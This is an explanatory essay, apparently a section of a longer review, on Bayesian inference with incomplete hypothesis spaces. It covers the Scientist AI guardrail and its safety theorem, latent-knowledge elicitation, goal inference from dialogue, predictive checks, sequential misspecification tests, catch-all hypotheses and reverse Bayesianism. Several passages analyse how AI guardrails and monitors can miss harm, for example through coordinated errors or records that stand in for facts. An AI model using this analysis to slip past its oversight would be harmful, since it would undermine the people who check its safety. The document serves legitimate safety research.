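Suppose we want to know the probability that running the plant today will hurt somebody, and there is a 2% probability that a valve has corroded. The probability of harm is 90% if the valve has corroded and 0.1% if it hasn't, so the overall probability is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.9%. If the Explainer never mentions corrosion and the Predictor answers as though the valve were sound, its answer will be 0.1%, about one-nineteenth of the correct probability.

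With a perfect Predictor, averaging over any set of statements would give the same answer, so it wouldn't matter if the Explainer left out an explanation. A missing proposal therefore causes approximation error rather than misspecification. Bengio and colleagues treat the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as a source of truth. In practice the Predictor will be imperfect, and it may do worst on explanations it has not been given.

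Several people and components therefore shape what the system believes:

| Choice | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which records count as facts and which as claims | The designers of the contextualization process |
| How much weight each causal model starts with | The designers of the prior |
| Which event counts as harm | The designers of the guardrail |
| Which statements to consider for a question | The trained Explainer |
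| How probable those statements are | The trained Predictor |

One rule requires the Explainer to consider the statement that X is true whenever the data show that somebody claimed X, but no such rule covers hazards that nobody has mentioned. The contextualization process is also still a list of requirements, with no algorithm that meets them.

Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition is enough here, because the definition affects only the guardrail, and the posterior can cover several interpretations of it.

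### Safety relative to the posterior

The main safety theorem concerns the Predictor that training produces. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

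The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot that has 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

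A missing hypothesis could make such errors far from independent. Suppose a Predictor's hypotheses don't include the possibility that a chatbot might slowly isolate people from their friends. It could then misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for the same reason, and the share of such Predictors might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues expect coordinated errors to create contradictions that training would penalise, but a Predictor that consistently leaves out one explanation need not contradict itself. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that R is small for specific scenarios.

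The posterior itself could also fail to capture this kind of isolation. Because the theorem measures danger by the posterior and not by the truth, a Predictor that matched that posterior and approved every exchange would then not count as dangerous, even if users were harmed.

### Asking for facts instead of reports

The Scientist AI offers a partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge by treating "the diamond is in the vault" and "the guard said that the diamond is in the vault" as different variables. In the original problem, the honest reporter and the human simulator are two ways of answering the same question. With the Scientist AI, an overseer can choose whether to ask about the diamond or about what a person would say.

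This works only if the first variable means what people take it to mean. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact can explain many records. If a compound is toxic, that explains laboratory results, hospital reports and warnings in several languages. A model without this fact would need a separate explanation for each record, which would make it longer and less probable. The researchers present this as an assumption to test, and suggest checking whether a system's answers stay consistent when the wording or language changes and whether it can distinguish a claim from the fact claimed.

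The argument is weakest in the hardest cases of the original problem, such as when all the records about a diamond come from one camera. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows the diamond in the vault" then explain the records equally well. The system's knowledge of diamonds and cameras from other sources may help distinguish the two hypotheses, but only if it carries over to kinds of tampering that no record describes.

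Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem. The Predictor's internal representations could contain beliefs that no statement in its language expresses, and its hidden layers might compute something that never appears in its answers. They argue that the safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because hidden knowledge would be dangerous only if it led to coordinated errors. This argument again depends on R being small.

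### Goals that come up in conversation

Assistance games need hypotheses about what a person wants, which people often work out as they talk. Ma and colleagues define an open-universe assistance game, in which a changing set of goals replaces a fixed reward parameter. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later add that it must be dairy-free. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies.

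Their method, called GOOD (for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), uses language models to update the set during the conversation. A model proposes new lists of goals, which may include things the person has only implied. A model also removes lists that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe. One placeholder for other, undefined goals always stays in the set.

One version of GOOD ranks the lists by showing a language model two at a time and asking which better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the model finds both lists equally likely, both are credited with a win, and if it finds both equally unlikely, both get a loss. A list with w win points and l loss points has the score

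(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

By default, the assistant treats a list as certain enough to act on if its score is at least 0.85 and a measure of the score's uncertainty is low enough. A list that wins its first three comparisons qualifies, with a score of 7/8. A list that has lost once needs eight wins to qualify.

This score measures how well a list performs relative to the other proposals, so it can be high even if every proposal leaves out something important. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method converges on the right goals.

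They also tested the ranking separately, on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the candidates were 20 rephrasings of the five answer options, so a correct answer was always included. Pairwise comparison ranked a correct candidate first every time, while simpler ways of asking a model did so for 56% to 63% of questions. In the other condition, a model generated ten candidates itself without seeing the options. Pairwise comparison then succeeded on 33% of questions, and no method exceeded 37%. No ranking method can succeed when the right answer isn't among the candidates, but the drop doesn't measure that problem alone, because hiding the options also made the task harder.

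The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and computer programming. In a smaller study, people rated the results for groceries and the robot as a percentage of the maximum score:

| Task | Model given the whole conversation | GOOD with pairwise ranking | GOOD with a single ranking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the shopping cart | 65 | 75 | 77 |
| Robot's actions | 44 | 63 | 62 |

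The programming tasks were to write Python functions on request and to fix five reported bugs that should each take less than 15 minutes. As in the other domains, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than the methods that didn't track goals, at a slightly higher cost per round.

Language models scored the main experiments, and their scores are only a rough guide to what people think. For the robot's actions, the model's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by 28 points, while people's scores differed by 2. The reported correlation of 0.85 between the model's ratings and people's was calculated from just three averages.

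A language model also simulated the user, following a written profile. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about preferences that people find hard to put into words, or that a language model wouldn't think of. The driver who avoids a school without mentioning it would be a harder test.

### How well language models propose

Scientific problems allow a stricter test, because an experiment can show that a proposal is wrong. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, used a language model only to propose hypotheses and weighed them with numerical methods. In one benchmark, the agent has to find the law relating the speed of a chemical reaction to seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements, nine textbook laws and up to 12 proposals from the language model, then chooses 22 more experiments. If its best law predicts badly, it prompts the language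 model for six more proposals.

The agent fits each law to the data and gives it a weight proportional to

(likelihood with the best-fitting parameters) × n^(−k/2)

for n measurements and k adjustable parameters. With 15 measurements, each extra parameter therefore has to make the data about four times as probable to be worth including.

In one run, the existing laws fitted the data badly after 15 measurements, and the language model proposed a new one that sharply reduced the error. Across the benchmark, the agent needed far fewer experiments than the other methods, including one that asked a language model to predict the results directly. In another benchmark on blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients, the agent added hidden variables for insulin's delayed effect and the glucose sensor's lag.

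The agent can also settle on the wrong law. In one reaction, the speed was proportional to a power of a concentration. After 15 measurements, the agent preferred a law in which the speed levels off at high concentrations. Its error was 0.115, above the maximum of 0.05 for a pass, while a rival program that evolves equations had an error of 0.018. Either the agent's pool lacked the power law, or the data did not yet favour it.

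Bad hypotheses do little damage when they are easy to test. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), a learner tries to work out the meanings of invented words. When the observations have ruled out every hypothesis about a word, a language model is given the record of observations and suggests up to five new rules. A program checks each rule against the whole record, then tests those that fit on four new cases. More capable models found rules for more of the difficult words, and no wrong translation went undetected with any of the models. A guardrail can't test its hypotheses about catastrophes on new cases in this way, so bad hypotheses could do more damage there.

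Without strict tests, the proposer's habits can influence the final beliefs. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses a language model in Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method that moves between hypotheses and is meant to spend time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. The language model suggests a revision of the current hypothesis, and the sampler accepts it with probability

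min(1, likelihood of the revision / likelihood of the current hypothesis)

The textbook rule also multiplies this ratio by the ratio of the priors and corrects for how likely the proposer is to move in each direction. Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal priors and fit equally well, but the language model proposes B from A 90% of the time and A from B 10% of the time. Without the correction, the sampler accepts every proposal and spends 90% of its time on B, so the language model's bias toward B acts as an unstated prior. The correction is hard to apply to text because many sentences can express the same hypothesis.

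Designers can prompt a language model to propose more varied hypotheses. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) prompts its language model for three distinct hypotheses, at least two of which must differ in their main mathematical form. At most one may refine an existing model. Every fifth round, the language model may also restore up to two discarded models, which the system refits to all the data. This can recover a hypothesis that was discarded too early, but not one that the language model never proposes.

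### Weighing a list and writing one

Language models have become much better at weighing hypotheses. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models' stated probabilities follow the rules of probability and Bayes' rule. One test looks for sets of bets that would guarantee the model a loss. For example, if a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, betting at those probabilities would mean paying 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1.

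Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior when a formula for it existed, and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

These successes concern problems in which the researchers supplied the hypotheses. In one environment, the model used experimental results to assign fictional proteins to classes from a fixed list. The researchers also used a game of Twenty Questions in which any animal could be a hypothesis. The model kept a short list of animals, which it filtered and extended in each round. Filbry and colleagues call this a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating, since an animal that isn't on the list has probability zero.

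Similarly, people often reason almost as Bayes' rule requires when they are given the candidate hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the candidates themselves. In *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017), the psychologists Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman proposed that this happens because people draw hypotheses at random, by a process that would match the posterior if it ran for long enough, but stop after drawing only a few.

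This explains why the wording of a question can change the answer. Suppose you ask people how likely it is that a room with a table in it also contains something beginning with C. The set of objects beginning with C is the same whichever examples you give, but mentioning chairs and curtains tends to raise people's estimates, because these are likely objects that they might not have thought of. Mentioning cannons and cows tends to lower the estimates, because people then use their few draws on unlikely objects.

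*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) also models people as considering only a few hypotheses at a time. A language model generates the candidate hypotheses, each with an English description and a short Python program that makes its predictions exact. Shorter descriptions have higher prior probability, and the likelihood depends on how well the program fits the evidence.

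If people judge this way, asking them to review an AI system's list of hazards is only a partial safeguard. They may weigh the hazards on the list well but underestimate the probability of hazards that aren't on it. A long list of far-fetched hazards could also make them less worried than a short list of likely ones.

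## Detecting that no hypothesis fits

People who review an AI system's list of hazards may suspect that it is incomplete, but a posterior gives no sign of a missing hypothesis, because it only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example with three models whose posterior probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third would seem safe to adopt even if a fourth model that nobody had thought of were, given the data, a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Adding the fourth model to the list would lower the third model's probability to about 0.001.

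The posterior does not show whether any hypothesis fits the data well, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data under the hypothesis space as a whole. If every hypothesis had made the data a million times less likely, that probability would be a million times smaller, but the posterior would be the same.

### Comparing predictions with data

In 1980, Box proposed using the sum that the posterior discards to check the model. In a prior predictive check, the analyst calculates the probability of each possible data set, averaging over the hypotheses by their prior weights. When the real data arrive, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the data sets that were no more probable than the real one. A tiny total means that either something very unusual has happened or the model, including its prior, is wrong.

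Suppose someone is certain that a five-sided spinning top is balanced, so that it lands on any given side 20% of the time. It then lands on one side, chosen in advance, eight times in ten spins. The posterior for "balanced" is still 1, because the hypothesis space contains nothing else, but the check gives a probability of about 1 in 13,000. Box's own calculation uses a prior that centres on 20% but allows other values, and the same check then gives 0.0013.

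A posterior predictive check asks instead whether the model, after learning from the data, could plausibly have produced them. Gelman, Meng and Stern, who developed the method in 1996, argued that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least check whether the model gives a reasonable summary of the data. The steps are:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
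3. Calculate a test statistic T, a number that summarises the feature of interest.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

With y for the real data and y_rep for a simulated set, that share estimates

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

In the example of the robot that sometimes injures people, the posterior has settled on hypothesis A after 1,000 jobs. Under A, the injury rate is 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 100. Let T be the number of injuries. A predicts an average of 0.1 injuries in 1,000 jobs, but about ten occur. About 90% of the simulated data sets contain no injuries, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 40 quadrillion. The check therefore almost rules out A, even though A's posterior probability is nearly 1.

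The result depends on the choice of T. If T were the number of quick jobs, A would pass, since it predicts 500 and about 500 occur. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general way to choose which checks to run, or to decide when a failed check requires a change to the model. The result also depends on whether the check uses the prior or the posterior. Before the first job, half the weight was on hypothesis B, which predicts 20 injuries in 1,000 jobs, so the prior predictive probability of ten or more injuries was about one half.

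Some Bayesians object that posterior predictive checks use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it, which makes misfit harder to find. If the robot's learner could set the injury rate to any value, its simulated injuries would match the real ones and this T would never signal a misfit. Andrew Gelman answers in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) that such a result just identifies a feature of the data that the model fits almost automatically. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) avoids the double use by fitting the model to one set of data and checking it against another.

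### Testing the whole space as data arrive

A robot's overseers would want to check after every job whether any hypothesis fits, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%. Sequential tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit α, however long they run.

Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, analyses a test of this kind for a whole class of hypotheses. It tracks

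W = (probability a flexible predictor gave the data) / (highest probability any hypothesis in the space gives the data)

and raises the alarm when W reaches 1/α. If some hypothesis in the space is true, W can never exceed the predictor's probability divided by the true hypothesis's. That ratio starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average, so by Ville's theorem, which also supports the harm bound, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

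When there are few possible outcomes, the predictor can learn how often each one happens. With three outcomes, it gives each a probability of (times seen so far + ½) / (jobs so far + 1½). Suppose α is 1%, so the alarm goes off when W reaches 100. If 150 of the first 300 jobs were quick, 147 were slow and three caused injuries, W is about 170. With 148 slow jobs and two injuries, it would be about 2.

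No test can do much better than this. Shekhar recalls a theorem that any test with a false-alarm limit of α that is sure to detect the misfit eventually must wait, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D

observations, where D is the divergence of the closest hypothesis from the truth, in nats. For the robot, D is about 0.036, so the average wait is at least 127 jobs, in which about 1.3 people get hurt.

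A is almost exactly right about everything except injuries, so nearly all the evidence that triggers the overseers' alarm has to come from people getting hurt. If the true injury rate and A's estimate were both a thousand times smaller, the minimum wait would be about a thousand times longer, but it would still include about 1.3 injuries. Waiting for harm may be tolerable when the injuries are minor, but not when the harm is a catastrophe that can happen only once. Overseers could also record near misses, which are more common, but this helps only if the hypotheses predict near misses and get them wrong in the same way as injuries.

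### Is checking part of Bayesian reasoning?

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating and is a large part of why Bayesian statistics works. They compare the scientist to an owner who has to supervise a manager, and the Bayesian software to the manager. The software calculates as though one of its hypotheses were exactly true, but the scientist doubts this and has to check the results by other means.

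In an example from research on American elections, Gelman's team first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the predictions against survey data showed a poor fit, so the team let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The team never calculated the probability that either model was true.

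In 1995 the statistician Mark Schervish gave the orthodox answer, which is that anyone willing to consider a model outside the space should add it to the space and update as usual. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody could list all the distributions that might be correct, and that scientists can reject a theory before they have another. By the start of the twentieth century, physicists had found enough anomalies to know that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

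Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are needed but disputes that they are un-Bayesian. Some theories in cognitive science treat perception as Bayesian inference over a very large set of possible patterns. An analyst who notices a curve in a graph of prediction errors may be doing this kind of inference over a larger hypothesis space that nobody has written down.

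Kruschke also argues that a failed check should lead to an expanded model, because p-values are ambiguous. In his example, 50 simulated data points follow a curve, with some outliers. A test statistic for curvature gives the straight-line model a p-value of 0.116, which is no reason to reject it. But when he expands the model to include curvature and allow for outliers, the posterior for the curvature term lies clearly away from zero. An analyst who wanted to reject the straight line could also have tried other test statistics until one gave a small p-value.

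The two positions differ less than they seem to. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) notes that if checks find fault with four models out of five and accept the fifth, they have already compared the models. For safety, it matters more that the checker has limits on either account. If Kruschke is right, an analyst can't notice a pattern missing from the library, and if Gelman and Shalizi are right, somebody still has to think of a test statistic that would reveal the fault. The sequential test has the same limitation, because its predictor learns how often injuries happen but would not detect that they happen on every hundredth job.

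### Checks without a human checker

In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) expected that an AI system would have no problem with inference, and they could just about imagine one that expanded its own models. But they didn't see how it could judge the difference between predictions and data without a "homunculus", a little person inside who looks at the graphs. They conceded that Kruschke might be right that this judgement could be Bayesian.

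*CriticAL* (2024) replaces the person who looks at the graphs with a language model, which proposes test statistics. A posterior predictive check then tests whether each discrepancy is significant. The checks therefore depend on which statistics the language model proposes.

Murphy's agent uses a simpler check. It asks a language model for new scientific laws when its best law predicts badly. In the general version of the algorithm, the agent predicts the result of each experiment before learning from it, and checks again after each round of new proposals. The first check is a fair test because the result is new, but the later ones are weaker because the agent has by then fitted its hypotheses to that result.

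The robot arm that estimated how well any reward function explained a person's behaviour ran the same general kind of check, as did the robot that obeyed every order during a trial period.

### What a check can miss

A hypothesis that is wrong only about situations that haven't come up will pass every check, as "comfort" would on the driver's ten trips. Some theorems about Bayesian prediction hold for any data. Gelman and Shalizi point out that these theorems guarantee that the learner will have predicted past data almost as well as its best model, but guarantee nothing about unobserved cases.

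Checks also can't distinguish hypotheses that differ only in situations where no data are collected. As long as the records are correct, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" both pass. Experiments can sometimes distinguish such hypotheses, and Murphy's agent chooses the experiments on which its hypotheses disagree most. But the experiment that would distinguish these two is to cause harm with the recorder off. Choosing experiments by disagreement also gives the agent no reason to test a prediction that all its hypotheses share, even if that prediction is wrong.

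A very flexible space may never fail a check. Suppose the space contains, for every possible sequence of outcomes, a hypothesis that predicts exactly that sequence. One of them always gives the data a probability of 1, so W can never rise above 1 and the alarm can never go off. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes more generally that if a class is too large, the usual kinds of sequential test may have no useful version. An infinite class can still be tested, but it has to rule something out. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023), for example, tests an infinite class of distributions that all have a single peak. Universal hypothesis spaces contain a program for every computable sequence, so designers who choose one to avoid leaving out the truth also lose this way of detecting that they have left it out. Jewson warns that even some very complex models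 may be misspecified.

False alarms are the opposite problem. Sequential tests limit the ones that arise by chance, and *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) gives a way to control the error rate over repeated rounds of criticism and revision. An alarm can also be correct but unimportant. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) explains that a test will reject any false model once the sample is large enough, and proposes judging a model by the sample size at which a test rejects it half the time.

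Suppose the robot's learner uses a hypothesis with the correct injury rate but says that 52% of jobs are quick, when the true figure is 50%. A sequential test with a 1% false-alarm limit would eventually reject this hypothesis, after at least 5,700 jobs on average. If the alarm shut the robot down, the cause would be an error that has nothing to do with safety. Gelman and Shalizi recommend test statistics that are sensitive to errors that would undermine the conclusions one cares about. They admitted in 2013 that they were still struggling with how to decide when a discrepancy is significant and what to do about it.

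Detecting that no hypothesis fits also doesn't show what is wrong with the hypotheses. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) presents a general method for detecting misspecification, but leaves open how to find which part of a model is wrong. The robot's overseers would learn from W that neither A nor B is true. They would still have to examine the injuries to see which number to change, and if neither hypothesis mentioned the cause, they would have to think of it themselves.

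## Making room for hypotheses nobody has stated

When a check shows that no hypothesis on a learner's list fits the data, somebody has to think of a new one, and that may take years. Until then, the learner could reserve some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Abner Shimony proposed it in 1970 as a way for Bayesians to keep an open mind.

The statistician George Barnard gave a reason to leave room for unstated hypotheses in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints in part. The probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list is complete, and Barnard thought that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

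### A hypothesis that makes no definite predictions

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If she started with equal priors, the odds are now 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless.

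Suppose she had instead given each kind of kitchen 45% and reserved 10% for the catch-all. To update, she needs the probability of five positive tests if neither hypothesis is true. Here is what three different guesses would lead her to believe:

| Assumed probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all | Posterior of "careless" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.07% | 99.9% |
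| 1 in 32, as if each test were a coin toss | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all the unstated hypotheses, weighted by their plausibility, so she has no basis for choosing a row. She can still compare the two kitchens, because the odds between them are 3.2 million to one in every row, but she can't tell how probable either hypothesis is. For this reason, Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number.

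*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) criticises the shortcut of estimating the likelihood from the most plausible alternatives and ignoring the rest. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that the kitchen is careful, 0.499 that it is careless, and 0.001 that the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. Leaving out contamination hardly changes the prior probability that the kitchen isn't careful, but it lowers the likelihood of five positives given that the kitchen isn't careful from about 0.0023 to 0.00032, a factor of seven.

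A guardrail would also need a probability of harm under the catch-all hypothesis. The cautious choice is to assume that harm is certain, but then the harm bound is 1 for every action, including doing nothing, as long as the catch-all stays in the credible set.

De Canson defends the catch-all in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that we can know a lot about it without being able to say what it contains. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry collections, you have good reason to expect some other kind. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, for example when the evidence doesn't clearly favour either of two theories.

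That is a fair answer to the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable probability. It helps less with updating on new data. Your friend's tastes make "something else" likely, but they give you little idea how heavy the parcel should be in that case.

### Unconceived alternatives

The history of science offers some evidence about how much probability to reserve. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued roughly as follows:

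1. Scientists have often accepted a theory because it explained the evidence better than any rival they could think of.
2. Later scientists repeatedly found a very different theory that explained the same evidence at least as well.
3. The earlier scientists had not considered and rejected this theory. They had never thought of it.
4. Today's scientists choose fundamental theories in much the same way.
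5. There are therefore probably serious alternatives to many of today's fundamental theories that nobody has thought of.

Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

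Critics mostly attack the fourth step. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that science has grown so fast that most scientific work is recent, and argued that the best theories have been stable over that recent period. Stanford replied that modern science may be more conservative, because peer review and competition for grants discourage unusual ideas. Other critics, including Anjan Chakravartty, accept that theories get replaced but argue that the new theories keep the parts that made the old ones successful. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is still accurate enough for building bridges.

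Partial success of this kind is less reassuring when we want to know what could go wrong. A list of explosion hazards from 1900 could not have included a nuclear chain reaction, however accurate the chemistry of the day was. Stanford's argument is a reason to reserve substantial probability for the catch-all when the hypotheses are fundamental theories, but we can't infer from it which actions would be dangerous if the missing theory were true.

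### Adding a hypothesis later

Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility that was missing from one's hypothesis space. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it only moves probability between hypotheses that already have some. John Earman suggested in 1992 that a new hypothesis could take its probability from the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes a possible cause of patients' symptoms in its own right.

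Earman worried that later theories would get less and less probability. If the catch-all starts with 10% and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains, the first gets 5% and the tenth about 0.01%. If the tenth were true, a harm bound with 95% confidence would need an α below about 0.000005, even if the hypothesis had been in the space from the start. Until somebody proposed the hypothesis, it would have no effect on the guardrail.

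The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for what should happen to the old hypotheses. If A and B are two of them, P is the old set of probabilities and P⁺ is the new one, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose you think there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, a 10% chance of snow, and a 50% chance of other weather. You then realise that it might be misty, and give mist 20%. The rule cuts every other probability by a fifth, so rain goes down to 32% and snow to 8%, and rain is still four times as likely as snow. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which would restore the old probabilities if you then learned that it wouldn't be misty.

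The rule doesn't determine how much probability mist should get. It also assumes that the new possibility has no bearing on whether rain or snow is more likely.

### When to keep the ratios

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes two cases that look the same on paper but need different treatment.

In the first case, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that the singer might be another tenant, and you give this possibility 20%. If you keep the ratio between Bob and the landlord the same, each gets 40%. That seems right, since the thought of another tenant gives you no reason to favour one over the other. The probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%.

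In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give "heads" and "lion" 50% each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side, and you give "Stonehenge" 20%. The coin is still fair, so "heads" should stay at 50% and "lion" should fall to 30%. Keeping the ratio between "heads" and "lion" would leave each with 40%, which would wrongly raise the probability of tails to 60%.

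Each case starts with two equally likely possibilities, and the new possibility shares a broader description with one of them: "tenant" with Bob, and "tails" with the lion. The right update keeps the ratio of probabilities between Bob and the landlord in the flat case, but between heads and tails in the coin case. Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both cases.

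In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe another way the rule can fail. Your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Then somebody suggests that the two of them might be planning a surprise party for your birthday.

Suppose you had thought an affair 5% likely and an ordinary friendship 95% likely. Suppose also that the chance of such a secret visit was 50% if they were having an affair and 1% if they were just friends. The visit makes the odds about 2.6 to 1 in favour of an affair. If the possibility of a party raises the chance of a secret visit between friends to 10%, the odds become 3.8 to 1 against an affair. Both hypotheses were already on your list, but thinking of a party changed how well friendship explained the visit.

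Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between two old hypotheses should stay the same only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. This sounds right but is hard to turn into a formula. Mahtani considers a version that counts a new possibility as irrelevant if it is incompatible with both old hypotheses. Stonehenge is incompatible with both "heads" and "lion", so this version wrongly keeps their ratio the same in the coin example.

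Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. If you had visited Bob's flat many times, learning that someone else lived there too would astonish you, but on your first visit it would hardly surprise you. These attitudes help determine what you should believe once the possibility occurs to you. A program that works from an explicit list of hypotheses may have nothing equivalent, so somebody would have to tell it which probability ratios to keep.

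### Replies to the counterexamples

One reply is that the examples combine two events. First you become aware of a possibility, which doesn't change the ratios, and then you learn something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply because nothing seems to prompt the learning. You don't observe anything new about your partner after hearing about the party.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the process into awareness revision, which changes the set of possibilities, and belief extension, which then assigns probabilities to the new set. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of awareness revision before we can state a rule for belief extension. This seems a promising way to treat the coin. Keeping the ratios gives the right answer in both cases, but only once you have decided that Stonehenge divides "tails"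 in two and that the other tenant is an addition to a list of people.

De Canson would treat every new possibility as a division of an old one, since the catch-all already existed and could be divided. Steele and Stefánsson object that a catch-all makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which a person with limited awareness cannot access.

The rule can also appear to fail when someone is slightly unsure of their prior. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) considers a person who has several candidate priors and acts on the most probable one. Suppose they give 90% to a prior that makes two hypotheses equally likely and 10% to a prior that makes one of them twice as likely as the other. When they become aware of something new, there may be ten ways to extend the first prior, each with 9%, but only one way to extend the second, which keeps its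 10%. They then act on the extension of the second prior, so the ratio they use changes from 1 to 2, even though each extension keeps the ratio of the prior it came from.

This failure depends on the person acting on a single prior. If they averaged over all the candidate priors, the average would not change. Schipper still expects reverse Bayesianism to be useful in economics, where it simplifies comparisons between people who are aware of different things.

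### Old evidence for a new hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn give a fuller procedure, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. Most of the time the learner updates as usual, but treats every probability as conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses. When somebody states a new hypothesis, the learner gives it part of the catch-all's prior, as if it had been on the list from the start, and calculates its posterior from all the data so far. The probabilities of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another. The catch-all's own prior and likelihood remain symbols without numerical values, so Earman's worry about running out of probability does not arise.

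The procedure addresses a problem that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count old observations in favour of new theories. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. But a Bayesian who already knows the evidence gives it probability 1, so updating on it again changes nothing.

The food inspector has the same problem. Five positive tests have a probability of only 0.00032 even for a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the test strips are contaminated. A failed predictive check could also raise this question. If the strips are contaminated, five positives are certain. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, the five results she already has give odds of 1 / 0.00032, or 3,125 to 1, in favour of contamination over a careless kitchen. If she thinks contaminated strips are rare and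 gives them a prior of only 1%, with the rest split equally, the odds are still about 63 to 1.

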